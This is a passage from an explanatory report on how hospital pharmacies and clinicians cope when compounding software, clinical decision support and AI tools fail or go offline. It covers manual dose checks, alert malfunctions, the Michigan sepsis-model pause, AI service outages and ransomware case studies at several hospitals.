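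A power cut is another reason to discard preparations, because it may stop the fans that keep the cleanroom air clean. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which publishes guidance for pharmacies, advises throwing away bags and vials that staff have already connected to tubing. Staff can move materials they haven't started mixing to a cleanroom that still works. If the outage is likely to last more than two hours, Wolters Kluwer recommends moving the whole operation where possible.

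Discarding a bag can also harm the patient waiting for it. Baxter (2024) warned that particles from some of its compounder parts could get into nutrition bags, and estimated that discarding a bag might delay treatment by up to 12 hours. The ward needs to know immediately so that the doctor can order something else in the meantime.

Next, the pharmacist ranks the waiting orders by urgency. The pharmacist asks each ward when the patient's current supply will run out and whether the doctor still wants the medicine, since the queue may no longer drop cancelled orders. A norepinephrine infusion with 40 minutes left comes first, closely followed by the first antibiotic dose for a patient with sepsis, while chemotherapy due tomorrow can wait.

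Before anyone mixes anything, the pharmacist looks for ready-made products. ISMP recommends buying ready-to-give doses from a manufacturer, or from an outside compounding company if no manufacturer makes the product. An outside company needs time and a correct order. ECRI's *Action Needed to Address Risk With Custom and Multi-Chamber Bag Parenteral Nutrition* advises sending nutrition orders during the day shift, so that a hospital pharmacist with the right expertise can check them first.

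For nutrition, the main substitute is the multi-chamber bag, which keeps the ingredients in separate compartments until just before use. The cost model in *Cost-Consequences Analysis of Increased Utilization of Triple-Chamber-Bag Parenteral Nutrition in Preterm Neonates* uses assumed error rates of 37% for bags that pharmacies mix by hand and 1% for ready-to-use bags, but 0.5% for both in the UK. Ready-made bags surely remove some chances for error, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also have fixed recipes, so a baby with dangerously high potassium cannot have a standard bag that contains potassium. In their *Multi-Chamber Bag Parenteral Nutrition Consensus Statements* (2025), ISMP and the American Society for Parenteral and Enteral Nutrition (ASPEN) base the choice on the patient and the setting.

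Staff prepare the rest by hand. They need the recipes on paper because the software normally supplies them, and ISMP has suggested that vendors provide readable copies for downtime. The technician sets out the materials for one product and scans each item's barcode or, if no scanner works, reads its name, strength and expiry date aloud. A second person then does an independent double check of the volumes, vials, bag and filled syringe before the technician injects the drug into the bag.

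This check is worth doing because a second person has a good chance of noticing a wrong vial or a tenfold error, the mistakes that do the most harm. However, Fan and colleagues cite one study in which people misread syringes by at least one graduation 4% of the time, and another in which a double check did not reliably detect wrong volumes.

If the pharmacy cannot mix injections at all, nurses may have to mix them on the ward. ISMP wants a second clinician to check the ingredients and volumes before mixing, and suggests that a pharmacist could do this by video.

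### Checking an empty syringe

Some pharmacies use the syringe pull-back method to check the dose after mixing. The technician injects the drug, then pulls the plunger of the empty syringe back to the 10 mL mark to show the pharmacist how much went in.

In the syringe pull-back method, a technician injects a drug, then pulls the empty syringe's plunger back to show the pharmacist how much she injected. The plunger shows only the volume she remembers or meant to inject. If she drew up 8 mL but read it as 10, she will pull back to 10. The syringe will also look the same if she injected twice or used the wrong vial. ISMP says nobody should use this method, yet Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Maximizing Automation in the IV Compounding Process* calls it commonplace.

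Looking at the full syringe takes no longer, and staff can still correct a mistake. In *Evaluating An Automated Compounding Workflow Software for Safety and Efficiency*, a study of 11,874 cancer drug preparations, weighing caught 797 wrong amounts (6.7%) before injection.

Measuring the liquid left in the vials is better than pull-back, but it also misses errors. Tang and colleagues had pharmacists check 350 nutrition bags for newborns both by measuring the leftover liquid and by weighing. Weighing found six faulty bags that the leftover check had missed. In four of them, the containers of the main fluids had held too much. The other two had wrong amounts of concentrated salt or calcium solution.

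### Weighing a dose by hand

A pharmacy that loses its software can still weigh doses if it has a working scale and a printed list of densities. For example, if a recipe calls for 10 mL of a drug with a density of 1.05 g/mL, the dose should weigh 10.5 g.

- Expected gain in weight: 10 × 1.05 = 10.5 g
- Actual gain: 9.4 g
- Volume added: 9.4 ÷ 1.05 = about 8.95 mL
- Shortfall: 1.05 mL, or about 10.5%

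Pharmacies generally accept a dose within 10% of the target, so this dose fails. If about 1 mL is left in the syringe, the technician probably did not empty it, and the pharmacist may let her inject the rest. If the syringe is empty, nobody knows where the missing drug went, and the pharmacy should discard the bag.

Density matters here because a technician who assumed that 1 mL weighs 1 g would read the gain as 9.4 mL, a shortfall of only 6%, and approve the bag.

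Weighing is less useful for small volumes because a scale error of 0.1 g is about 1% of a 10 mL dose of this drug but nearly 10% of a 1 mL dose. The University of North Carolina's pharmacies skip the weight check for preparations under 2 mL, so those doses depend on a second person reading a small syringe correctly.

Staff can also miss a serious error if they weigh only the finished bag. Tang and colleagues accept a bag that is up to 5% too heavy. If a newborn's bag should weigh 100 g, an extra 4 mL of concentrated potassium chloride would add about 4.2 g, and the bag would pass. Staff should therefore weigh the bag after adding each high-risk ingredient, especially potassium.

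### How many doses staff can make

Suppose a pharmacy normally makes 240 doses a day, and each takes six minutes by hand. Making them all by hand would take 24 staff-hours, or three people working eight hours each without a break.

Six minutes is realistic only for the mixing and the pharmacist's checks, which took just under six minutes by hand in Toronto. Watford's staff also counted paperwork, gathering materials and labelling, and their figures work out at about 45 minutes per dose by hand. At that rate, 240 doses would need about 180 staff-hours. Both pharmacies were making cancer drugs, which need more care than most injections, so a typical hospital would probably fall between the two times.

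The same difference explains why the two studies' results on speed seem to conflict. Mixing took 80 seconds longer with the software in Toronto, while Watford saved 18 minutes per dose over the whole process. In an outage, mixing may go slightly faster, but the paperwork will slow the whole process. Losing a robot may not slow the mixing either. Nurgat's team, cited by Shin and colleagues, found that people could make in two to three hours what their robot made in seven. Those people may be hard to find, though, if the hospital has given them other work since the robot arrived.

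If only two people are available for six hours each, they can prepare 120 doses at six minutes per dose. The other 120 have to be obtained ready-made, replaced with a tablet or another form, or delayed.

Making fewer different products helps the two of them reach that number. If intensive care agrees to one strength of norepinephrine, they can make ten identical bags from one recipe and one calculation, whereas ten different products would need ten of each and put more look-alike vials on the bench. ISMP allows pharmacies without compounding technology to prepare several bags together if the drug, dose and route are the same.

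## When decision support or an AI tool stops, or is wrong without warning

A pharmacy can mix an injection correctly by hand and still send the wrong drug for that patient. Catching such errors is largely the job of clinical decision support software, most of which follows rules that people have written. For example, a rule might trigger a warning when a doctor orders a penicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. When the software is down, no warnings appear, and staff have to make the checks themselves.

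Staff first need to know which checks they had. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Nearly all of their hospitals had warnings about drug interactions (28) and allergies (27), but only 16 had software that adjusted doses for poor kidney function. A doctor who changes hospitals may rely on a check that the new hospital never had.

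### Replacing the lost checks

| Lost check | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Ask the patient or family, and look for an allergy wristband | The patient may be unconscious or confused |
| Interaction | A pharmacist at the bedside compares the new drug with everything the patient takes | The list may leave out medicines taken at home |
| Dose limit | A printed table of usual and maximum doses | The table may be out of date, or the patient's weight wrong |
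| Kidney function | Phone the laboratory for the latest result, then use a printed table of reduced doses | The result may be old |

"Any allergies?" is a weak question because people forget, or don't count a rash from years ago. Asking "Has a medicine ever made you ill, and what happened?" gets a fuller answer. The clinician still has to connect the answer to the drug, because a patient who knows she is allergic to penicillin is unlikely to recognize that piperacillin-tazobactam contains a penicillin.

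The kidney check is easy to forget because the usual dose looks right. Suppose an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg needs enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a clot in her lung. The usual dose is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, or 60 mg. Her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, is 1.5 mg/dL, which is only modestly raised. A standard formula, Cockcroft-Gault, estimates how well her kidneys clear it:

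- (140 − age) × weight: 60 × 60 = 3,600
- Adjustment for women: 3,600 × 0.85 = 3,060
- Divided by 72 × creatinine: 3,060 ÷ 108 = about 28 mL per minute

The US labelling for enoxaparin recommends one dose a day instead of two when creatinine clearance is below 30 mL per minute. Without the calculation, she would get twice the recommended amount and could bleed. The formula assumes that her creatinine is stable. If her kidneys are failing quickly, the rise in creatinine lags behind the loss of kidney function, and her true clearance is lower than 28.

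One pharmacist cannot repeat every check for every patient. New orders for high-risk medicines should come first. The software has already checked the older orders, so those need another look only if the patient's condition has changed. Nobody knows how many errors these substitute checks catch in an outage.

Some alerts hardly need replacing when they stop. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined alerts that interrupt the user at the Mayo Clinic, excluding interaction and allergy warnings. Staff dismissed the eight most common about 95% of the time, and several of those concerned discharge planning or paperwork. Drug warnings seem more useful. The *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* interviewed 15 hospital clinicians. One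 said medication alerts change treatment, while another couldn't recall ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the sepsis flag.

### Four malfunctions at one hospital

Staff can only replace an automated check if they know it has stopped working. Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions in outpatient software that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had written itself.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
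|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody edited the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | A review of alert counts, after the alert had resumed |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained at once |
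| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

Amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, can damage the thyroid, so the hospital's software issued an alert when patients taking it were due a yearly blood test. The software identified the drug by the code 40. When the code changed to 7099, alerts continued for patients already on the drug because their records kept the old code. Patients who started the drug after the change got no alerts, but they weren't due one for a year anyway. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. The fault was discovered when Wright was demonstrating the software and the alert failed to appear for several test patients.

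The lead alert stopped because somebody had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule without specifying which values to match, so no child could meet them. The alerts for children aged one, three and four still worked. Nobody had recorded the edit in the change log, and a fault in the automatic audit log had corrupted the rule's history, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had looked like.

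The two faults that produced extra alerts were obvious. After the upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed recommendations for a mammogram and a Pap smear. Even so, the aspirin fault took several weeks to trace and fix. Users often knew about the faults when the hospital's safety leaders and software developers did not, which suggests that complaints weren't reaching the right people.

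Wright and colleagues estimated the missing and extra alerts by comparing each count with the number expected for that date and day of the week. One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was much smaller than the number of alerts. The study did not measure harm, and a late lead test is not an emergency. But the same mechanism applies in urgent care, where an allergy rule that looks for an outdated drug code would also fail without warning.

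Of the 29 officers surveyed, 27 had seen at least one malfunction at their own hospital, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The officers were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey cannot show how common malfunctions are nationally.

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues analysed a larger collection of 68 cases from 14 US sites, most of which used commercial software. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should have. Users reported 37 of the cases. Missing alerts are probably under-represented, because people rarely report a warning they didn't see.

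In one emergency department, staff kept dismissing an alert that suggested insulin, with comments such as "Patient already received insulin". The alert's rule missed some earlier doses, so a doctor who trusted it could have given a second one. At another hospital, the link to an outside service that advises on scan orders failed for four days. Its alert went from appearing more than 1,000 times a day to not appearing at all. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring detected the failure.

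*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases. A common cause was a rule that treated drugs that act only locally, such as some creams, as if they reached the whole body.

### Watching the alert counts

Because people don't notice when alerts stop, hospitals need software or an analyst to watch for missing ones. Suppose a warning about giving two blood thinners together appears about 40 times a day, then one day appears only twice. If the alerts arise independently, the daily count will typically vary by about the square root of 40, or 6.3. Nearly every normal day will fall within three times that distance of the average, between 21 and 59, so a count of 2 is far outside the normal range.

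The analyst should first compare it with other Tuesdays and check whether the hospital is unusually empty or has changed how it prescribes. The quickest test is to enter the two drugs for a fictional patient in the live system. If no warning appears, the hospital should immediately tell doctors and pharmacists and start the manual interaction check, even if the cause is still unknown.

If alerts are counted only once a day, a fault can go unnoticed for a day. If an alert that fires 40 times a day were equally likely to fire at any time, it would be silent by chance in only about one in 800 four-hour periods. But a hospital that checked 1,500 such alerts every four hours would get about 11 false alarms a day. It makes sense to check this often only for the few alerts whose loss could kill someone.

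Slow declines are harder to catch. The amiodarone alert lost 29% of its expected appearances overall. The same loss would take the example from 40 a day to 28, which is within the normal range for any single day. The drop would be visible in monthly totals, which would be about 840 instead of 1,200, if they were compared with a period before the decline began.

Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for alerts whose daily rate had at least doubled or halved. Of the 11 alerts that staff dismissed most often, three had risen sharply, including one warning that a patient was not under the right infection precautions. The team found no software fault, and that alert had surged around the time the Mayo Clinic ended universal masking. A change in the count is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a malfunction. Ranking alerts by volume can also miss an alert that has stopped firing, because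 it falls to the bottom of the list.

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (2017) compared two ways of finding faults in past data. Expert inspection of the graphs was robust but laborious. Statistical limits like those in the example worked reasonably well where they could be used.

Counting alerts cannot find every fault. In 14 of the 68 cases, the alert appeared for the right patients but with the wrong text or the wrong suggested action. Counting also works poorly for rare alerts, because one that normally appears twice a year can stop without a noticeable change in the count. Hospitals need to test these alerts regularly with fictional patients. Wright and colleagues recommended in 2016 that hospitals test rules in the live system after every related change and major upgrade, but some of the sites they studied later had policies against testing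 there.

### Michigan switches off a sepsis model

AI tools that learn from data instead of following written rules can fail in the same ways. They can also become less suitable when the patient population changes, even if nobody modifies the software. The best-documented early case is from 2020, and the tools have changed since.

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large supplier of electronic health records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were too many.

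In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Within three weeks of the first COVID-19 cases, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

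This does not show that the model had become less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, what nurses did instead during the pause or how patients fared. They argued that even correct alerts are disruptive if nobody has time to respond, and that a hospital using AI must be able to assess and disable it quickly.

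Other research suggests the pause did little harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses could not easily have noticed this, because they see alerts one patient at a time. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's performance varied across nine hospitals in data from 2020 to 2022, so good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at another.

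Models can also become less accurate over time without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive care records from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms. A single nurse would not notice one extra missed case per 100 patients.

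### How AI tools differ from written rules

AI is now common in medicine. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used it. In urgent care, the main uses include predicting sepsis, moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, writing notes from speech and answering clinical questions.

Like a rented record system, many of these tools run in a supplier's data centre and can fail there. The supplier can also replace the model without any visible change on screen. An analyst can read a written rule to find which condition has changed, as Wright's team eventually did with the lead alert, but can't read a large model this way, so the hospital has to test the model's answers.

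Chatbot errors can be hard to spot because they sound right. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes asking a chatbot whether surgical staff could place a return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of the body, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said they could, which would put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI does not name the model or give an error rate, and chatbots have improved since, so the example shows only what such an error looks like.

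Experienced people follow wrong advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch's team in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than in real use, so the size of the drop may not apply to a working hospital.

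A missing prompt may do similar harm. Sánchez describes another study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. If emergency staff behave the same way, a scan-reading tool that stops flagging anything but still looks switched on could be more dangerous than no tool. Nobody has shown this in emergency care, and the study was small.

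There may also be no manual routine to return to. A hospital that once used paper can go back to it when its ordering system fails. But AI guidance can let people with little training take ultrasound images of the heart, including in emergencies. In *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, Bennett, Wild and colleagues (2026) warn that these operators may be unable to recognize a poor image or an important abnormality. If the guidance fails, they have no earlier skill to fall back on, and the hospital needs someone else to do the scan. A study of colonoscopy suggests that even trained staff may be out of practice.

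### Outages and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

The public record is most complete for dictation and note-writing tools, because Microsoft posts notices about its Dragon products and the tracking site IsDown republishes them. One of these products, Dragon Copilot, listens to a consultation and drafts the note.

On 28 August 2026, a power problem at a US data centre disrupted Dragon Copilot for about eight hours, according to IsDown's *Possible DAX/Dragon Copilot Impact* (2026). Doctors using the standalone version could still record but could not open the finished summaries. Those using it inside the patient record still received summaries, but the Copilot panel was unavailable or unreliable. Microsoft moved the service to backup equipment, found that the problem continued, and moved it back once power returned.

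A partial failure like this can mislead a busy doctor. Suppose an emergency doctor records her assessment of a patient with chest pain, sees that the recording has worked, and sends him to intensive care, where the team cannot open the summary. If the summary was the only place she mentioned his dose of blood thinner, the team may give him a second dose.

IsDown's *Nuance Dragon Medical Outage History* counts 15 incidents in the year to June 2026, all rated minor in the notices it lists. They vary widely:

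- In March and April, the mobile app crashed or stopped recording intermittently for about 20 days.
- In April, an update to a web browser broke part of the administrators' console.
- In May, new recordings produced no draft notes for 25 minutes.
- In June, notes were late and a backlog of orders built up for about two hours.

The order backlog is the most worrying problem for urgent care. Microsoft processed the delayed orders once the service was back, so an order that a doctor had re-entered by hand could have gone through twice. Before giving anything from a backlog, a nurse should check whether the patient has already had it.

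These are counts of notices, not affected patients, and some durations run until Microsoft closed the case, possibly long after most users had recovered. They also provide little information about other products. Sepsis and imaging tools may fail less often, or their suppliers may publish less. ECRI has begun to collect reports of AI errors, which may eventually show which explanation is right.

AI models can also become unavailable for non-technical reasons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, late on Friday 12 June 2026. The US government had used export controls to bar foreigners from using them. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the order also covered non-citizens inside the country, and Anthropic said it had no option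 but to disable the models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

This shows how fast a supplier can withdraw a model, but is not evidence that any patient was harmed. A hospital may not know which model its tools depend on, because it buys a product from one company that rents the model from another. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests reviewing how far such models are built into other tools.

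Hospitals also drop tools deliberately, and a planned withdrawal gives staff time to prepare. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports on health systems abandoning AI products, including the cameras that Renown, a US health system, used to detect falls.

### What a fallback for an AI tool needs

The plan should name a manual method and specify the task, who does it and when, because an instruction like "use clinical judgement" is too vague to follow at three in the morning.

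| Tool | Manual method |
|---|---|
| Sepsis prediction | The nurse scores each set of vital signs and calls a doctor at an agreed score |
| Urgent scan triage | The scanner technician phones the stroke team as soon as the scan is done, and a radiologist reads it next |
| Note-writing | The doctor writes down the diagnosis, allergies, drugs given and plan before the patient moves |
| Question-answering | Staff phone a pharmacist or use a printed drug reference |

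For stroke, Sánchez cites a four-centre trial of 243 treated patients in which automatic detection of a blocked brain artery brought forward the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes. The tool also sent a group message to the team, so a prompt phone call might recover some of that time if the tool fails. The sepsis method has weaker support. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals used simple scores before AI, but that neither kind of sepsis warning system had reliably improved outcomes. The other two methods come from ordinary downtime practice.

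If an AI model stops, a second model might keep a note-writing tool running. A backup sepsis model, however, needs its own testing and alert threshold. A backup in the same data centre as the original may fail with it. A model that runs on the hospital's own computers avoids the supplier's outages but can still be wrong.

**A visible sign can show staff that a tool is off.** An empty space where the sepsis score should be could mean that the risk is low or that no score was calculated. A message such as "Sepsis score unavailable since 14:10" removes that ambiguity. Some tools already display messages like this. During a dictation fault in December 2025, users saw a "Resiliency Mode" message when they logged in, according to IsDown's *Possible DMO Impact* (2025), and in August 2026 IsDown listed messages such as "Ambient recorder failed to load". The unnoticed four-day failure at the scan-advice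 service is direct evidence that staff can miss the loss of a tool that gives no such sign. The breast-screening study supports the idea that the lack of a prompt changes what people see, but it applies to urgent care only by analogy.

A message helps only if the tool can detect its own failure.

The Michigan pause is evidence that hospitals need someone with the power to switch off an AI model. Each hospital can set its own threshold for doing so, starting from how many alerts its staff can answer. Wong and colleagues measured an increase from about 40 alerts a day to 57 per hospital, averaged over the 24 hospitals. If each alert takes a nurse 15 minutes, the work grows from 10 hours a day to about 14. A hospital with 12 nurse-hours available could answer 48 alerts a day, so it might review the model as soon as the count passes 48 and pause it if nobody can find extra staff.

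When an error is dangerous, one case should be enough to stop the tool, even if such errors are rare. For example, if a question-answering tool recommends ten times the correct dose of morphine, the hospital shouldn't wait for a second error. The person with authority to stop the tool must be reachable at night and know how to turn off one function without shutting down the whole patient record system.

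**Staff capacity for the returned work.** When a hospital switches off an AI tool, staff must take over its work. The average hospital in the Michigan comparison had about 276 patients at the time of the surge. If nurses score each patient for sepsis twice a day, and each score takes one extra minute, that adds about nine hours of nursing time a day. Pausing the model would then free 14 hours but add nine hours of scoring. These times are assumptions, so each hospital should time its own staff.

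Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to alerts from models. No study here measures how much work returns to staff when an AI tool fails. If the staff who used to do that work have gone, the hospital may have to drop less urgent work or send some patients elsewhere.

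The contract with an AI supplier should require notice before the model changes, name the version in use, and give the hospital time to test the new version or stay with the old one. The evidence for this comes from older software. In the 2016 survey, 18 of the 29 officers linked malfunctions to upgrades of the patient record, and 18 linked them to changes in codes or data fields. It is reasonable to expect similar malfunctions when a supplier changes an AI model, though nobody has counted them.

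The hospital can keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and run them through the tool after each update. A small set reveals only large faults. If a tool gets all 50 cases right, its true error rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 6%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. If it gets 300 out of 300 right, that limit falls to about 1%. The set should include both patients who need urgent treatment and patients who look ill but don't need it, because a model that flags everyone would pass a test containing only emergencies.

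## Long outages on paper and the return to normal systems

Hospitals mostly write their downtime plans for short outages. Vizient, a US healthcare consultancy, says most plans suit outages of 24 hours or less. John Clark, a senior pharmacist at the University of Michigan's health system, put the limit at one to three days in KFF Health News' *Experts*, a June 2024 article about a cyberattack that had lasted for weeks. After a few days, working on paper starts to cause problems of its own.

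### What changes after the first day

Printed records soon go out of date. If a ward prints its medication lists just after the system fails, and doctors change one order in ten each day, about 41% of the printed orders will have changed after five days. Many of the patients will have gone home, and those admitted since the printing won't be on the lists. Staff should copy the list onto a handwritten record on the first day and cross out the printout, so that nobody gives a medicine from it later. Handwritten sheets also fill up after a few days, and staff may leave out an order when they copy them again.

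Supplies also run out during a long outage. Vizient warns that pharmacies often reorder paper and toner through automatic systems that stop when the computers do, and that few hospitals keep many blank prescription forms. A hospital that sends 60 patients home a day with four prescriptions each would need 240 forms a day if each form held one medicine. Vizient suggests finding out in advance how many electronic prescriptions the hospital issues daily, agreeing with suppliers how to order drugs without a computer, and asking local pharmacies to honour paper prescriptions.

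The staff who cope best on paper are likely to be overworked during a long outage. *Clinicians' experiences and reflections from a health system cyberattack* (Haase, Whitworth and Yalamanchili, 2021) describes an intensive care team at Universal Health Services, a US hospital company hit by a cyberattack in September 2020. Clinicians who had used paper charts before adapted more easily, and the unit's pharmacists helped others write orders. If few staff have this experience, managers should spread them across shifts instead of calling them all in on the first night. Vizient advises against exhausting staff in the first week because the return to normal systems also means long hours.

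Workarounds meant for one night can become routine because nobody has decided when they should end. A ward may still be getting medicines on critical override, the setting that bypasses pharmacist review, long after the pharmacy could have started reviewing paper orders. Staff can go through each workaround at a daily meeting and decide whether the ward still needs it.

### Humber River Hospital, June 2021

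In *Code Grey*, Albert Karas, the pharmacy director at Humber River Hospital in Toronto, describes a long outage from the pharmacy's side. Malware struck the hospital at about 2 a.m. on 14 June 2021. To stop it from encrypting files, the hospital immediately shut down all its computers and servers, more than 3,000 in total. Staff lost access to patient records and most of the pharmacy's automation at the same time. The COVID-19 pandemic had already exhausted them.

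Normally, a central machine packed and labelled single doses, which went to the wards in carts. Dispensing cabinets held other medicines, including controlled drugs. When the machine was down, the pharmacy set up manual picking stations. Staff separated the most frequently used medicines from the rest and arranged each station alphabetically. This makes a medicine quick to find, but it puts similar names such as hydralazine (for blood pressure) and hydroxyzine (for itching) side by side. A second team member checked every medicine.

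Packing thousands of single doses by hand would have taken too long, so Karas asked other hospitals for doses they had already packed and labelled. The pharmacy refilled the cabinets every day and increased the stock of some medicines. It also split its staff into teams, some to fill carts and others to do clinical work. The teams met several times a day to share news and solve problems.

Each patient needed a paper medication administration record, and staff had to add every new order by hand. Pharmacists also wrote their notes in the paper chart. The doctor and nurse could see the pharmacist's concerns there, but only if they had the right chart in front of them.

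Afterwards, the pharmacy assembled a "Code Grey box", named after the hospital's code for a loss of essential services. It contains printed procedures, staffing information, schedules and call-back lists. Karas also advises keeping printed copies of medicine labels, order forms and administration records, since the printers may not work. The hospital strengthened the backup for its patient records, gave pharmacy systems higher priority for repair, and began exploring whether its pharmacy machines could run without the network.

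The account gives useful practical detail, but it comes from the manager who led the response and includes no count of errors or delays. It cannot show whether the double checks caught many mistakes or whether patients missed doses.

### Ascension, May 2024

The attack on Ascension, a Catholic chain of 140 US hospitals, began on 8 May 2024. Staff lost access to patient records, some phones, and systems for ordering tests and medicines.

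More than a week later, nurses described the effects in Michigan Public's *"It is not safe." Ascension nurses raising alarm during ransomware attack*. One surgical nurse in Rochester, Michigan, said she took a doctor's paper order to the dispensing cabinet and overrode everything, without a pharmacist seeing the order first. "I'm the only check," she said. Several nurses mentioned RaDonda Vaught, who was convicted after the fatal override at Vanderbilt.

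Staff faxed orders to the laboratory and imaging departments, and some results went to the wrong department or arrived nearly a week after the order. An emergency nurse in Detroit said she had twice faxed an order for an urgent scan. The imaging department lost the first copy and could not read the second because it had come through sideways, and nobody phoned to tell her.

KFF Health News later named three nurses who said they had nearly given a wrong dose or drug. Marvin Ruckle almost gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing, and Lisa Watson almost gave a critically ill patient the wrong medicine because she couldn't scan it. Watson had used paper for about half her career, but she said hospitals back then had ways to get orders to other departments quickly that no longer existed.

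Unnamed staff reported two cases of serious harm. In one, a man received another patient's narcotic after a paperwork mix-up and needed a ventilator. In the other, a woman with low blood sugar died after staff waited four hours for laboratory results that never came. Privacy laws prevented journalists from checking either account against medical records.

The company told Michigan Public that staff were trained to maintain high-quality care during downtime and were "working to ensure patient care continues with minimal to no interruption". It declined to answer questions about the nurses' specific concerns. In June, it said it was confident that its hospitals continued to provide quality care.

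The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because a hospital can keep nearly all its services running while those services become less safe. The nurses mainly complained that planned operations continued at the usual pace while laboratory results were missing. KFF Health News reported that at least 125 staff at the Rochester hospital signed a petition asking for fewer planned operations and non-emergency admissions.

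The nurses' accounts are not enough to establish how often errors happened across 140 hospitals, because reporters heard from people who were worried enough to speak, and the union at Rochester was pressing the company for changes. But staff in three states described similar failures in some detail, and the company published no figures to counter them. It is reasonable to conclude that the outage put patients at risk, though the number harmed is unknown. Neprash and colleagues' estimate of deaths from ransomware attacks covers 2016 to 2021, so it does not include this attack.

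On 14 June, 37 days after the attack began, Ascension said it had restored access to electronic records across its network. It warned that information collected during the outage might be temporarily inaccessible. If a patient developed a drug allergy in late May and returned in mid-June, the allergy could therefore have been missing from the electronic record that staff saw.

### Monadnock Community Hospital, November 2026

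A current outage shows how unreliable restoration dates can be. Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, detected network problems on 8 November 2026. Its phones and other systems were down the next day, and it began diverting ambulances. Phone service returned on 15 November. The hospital later attributed the outage to a "cyber incident", which federal law enforcement is investigating.

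The first estimate was that Monadnock Community Hospital's server outage could last until 18 November (McLaughlin, 2026, *Hospital server outage could continue until Nov. 18*). The hospital then cancelled some major elective surgery until 23 November (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital confirms cyber incident*). The expected end of the outage moved to 30 November, but that date passed too. By 2 December, the hospital had restored several smaller internal programs but was no longer giving an end date (McLaughlin, 2026, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*).

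The latest status comes from a blog post, *THE HOSPITAL IS OPEN. THE COMPUTERS AREN’T* (Hicks, 2026), which cites the hospital's website. On the afternoon of 4 December, the hospital was still diverting ambulances, though its emergency department remained open. Outpatient laboratory tests, outpatient imaging and some major elective surgery were unavailable. Hicks found no evidence that anyone had died as a direct result.

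The first estimate implied an outage of about 10 days. A pharmacy that had doubled this as a precaution and bought forms for 20 days would have run out before the end of November. It is safer to keep a week's supply in hand and top it up until the systems are back. Hughes (2026), in *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack*, quotes an expert who says long recoveries have become a problem across the industry.

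### Reducing the work

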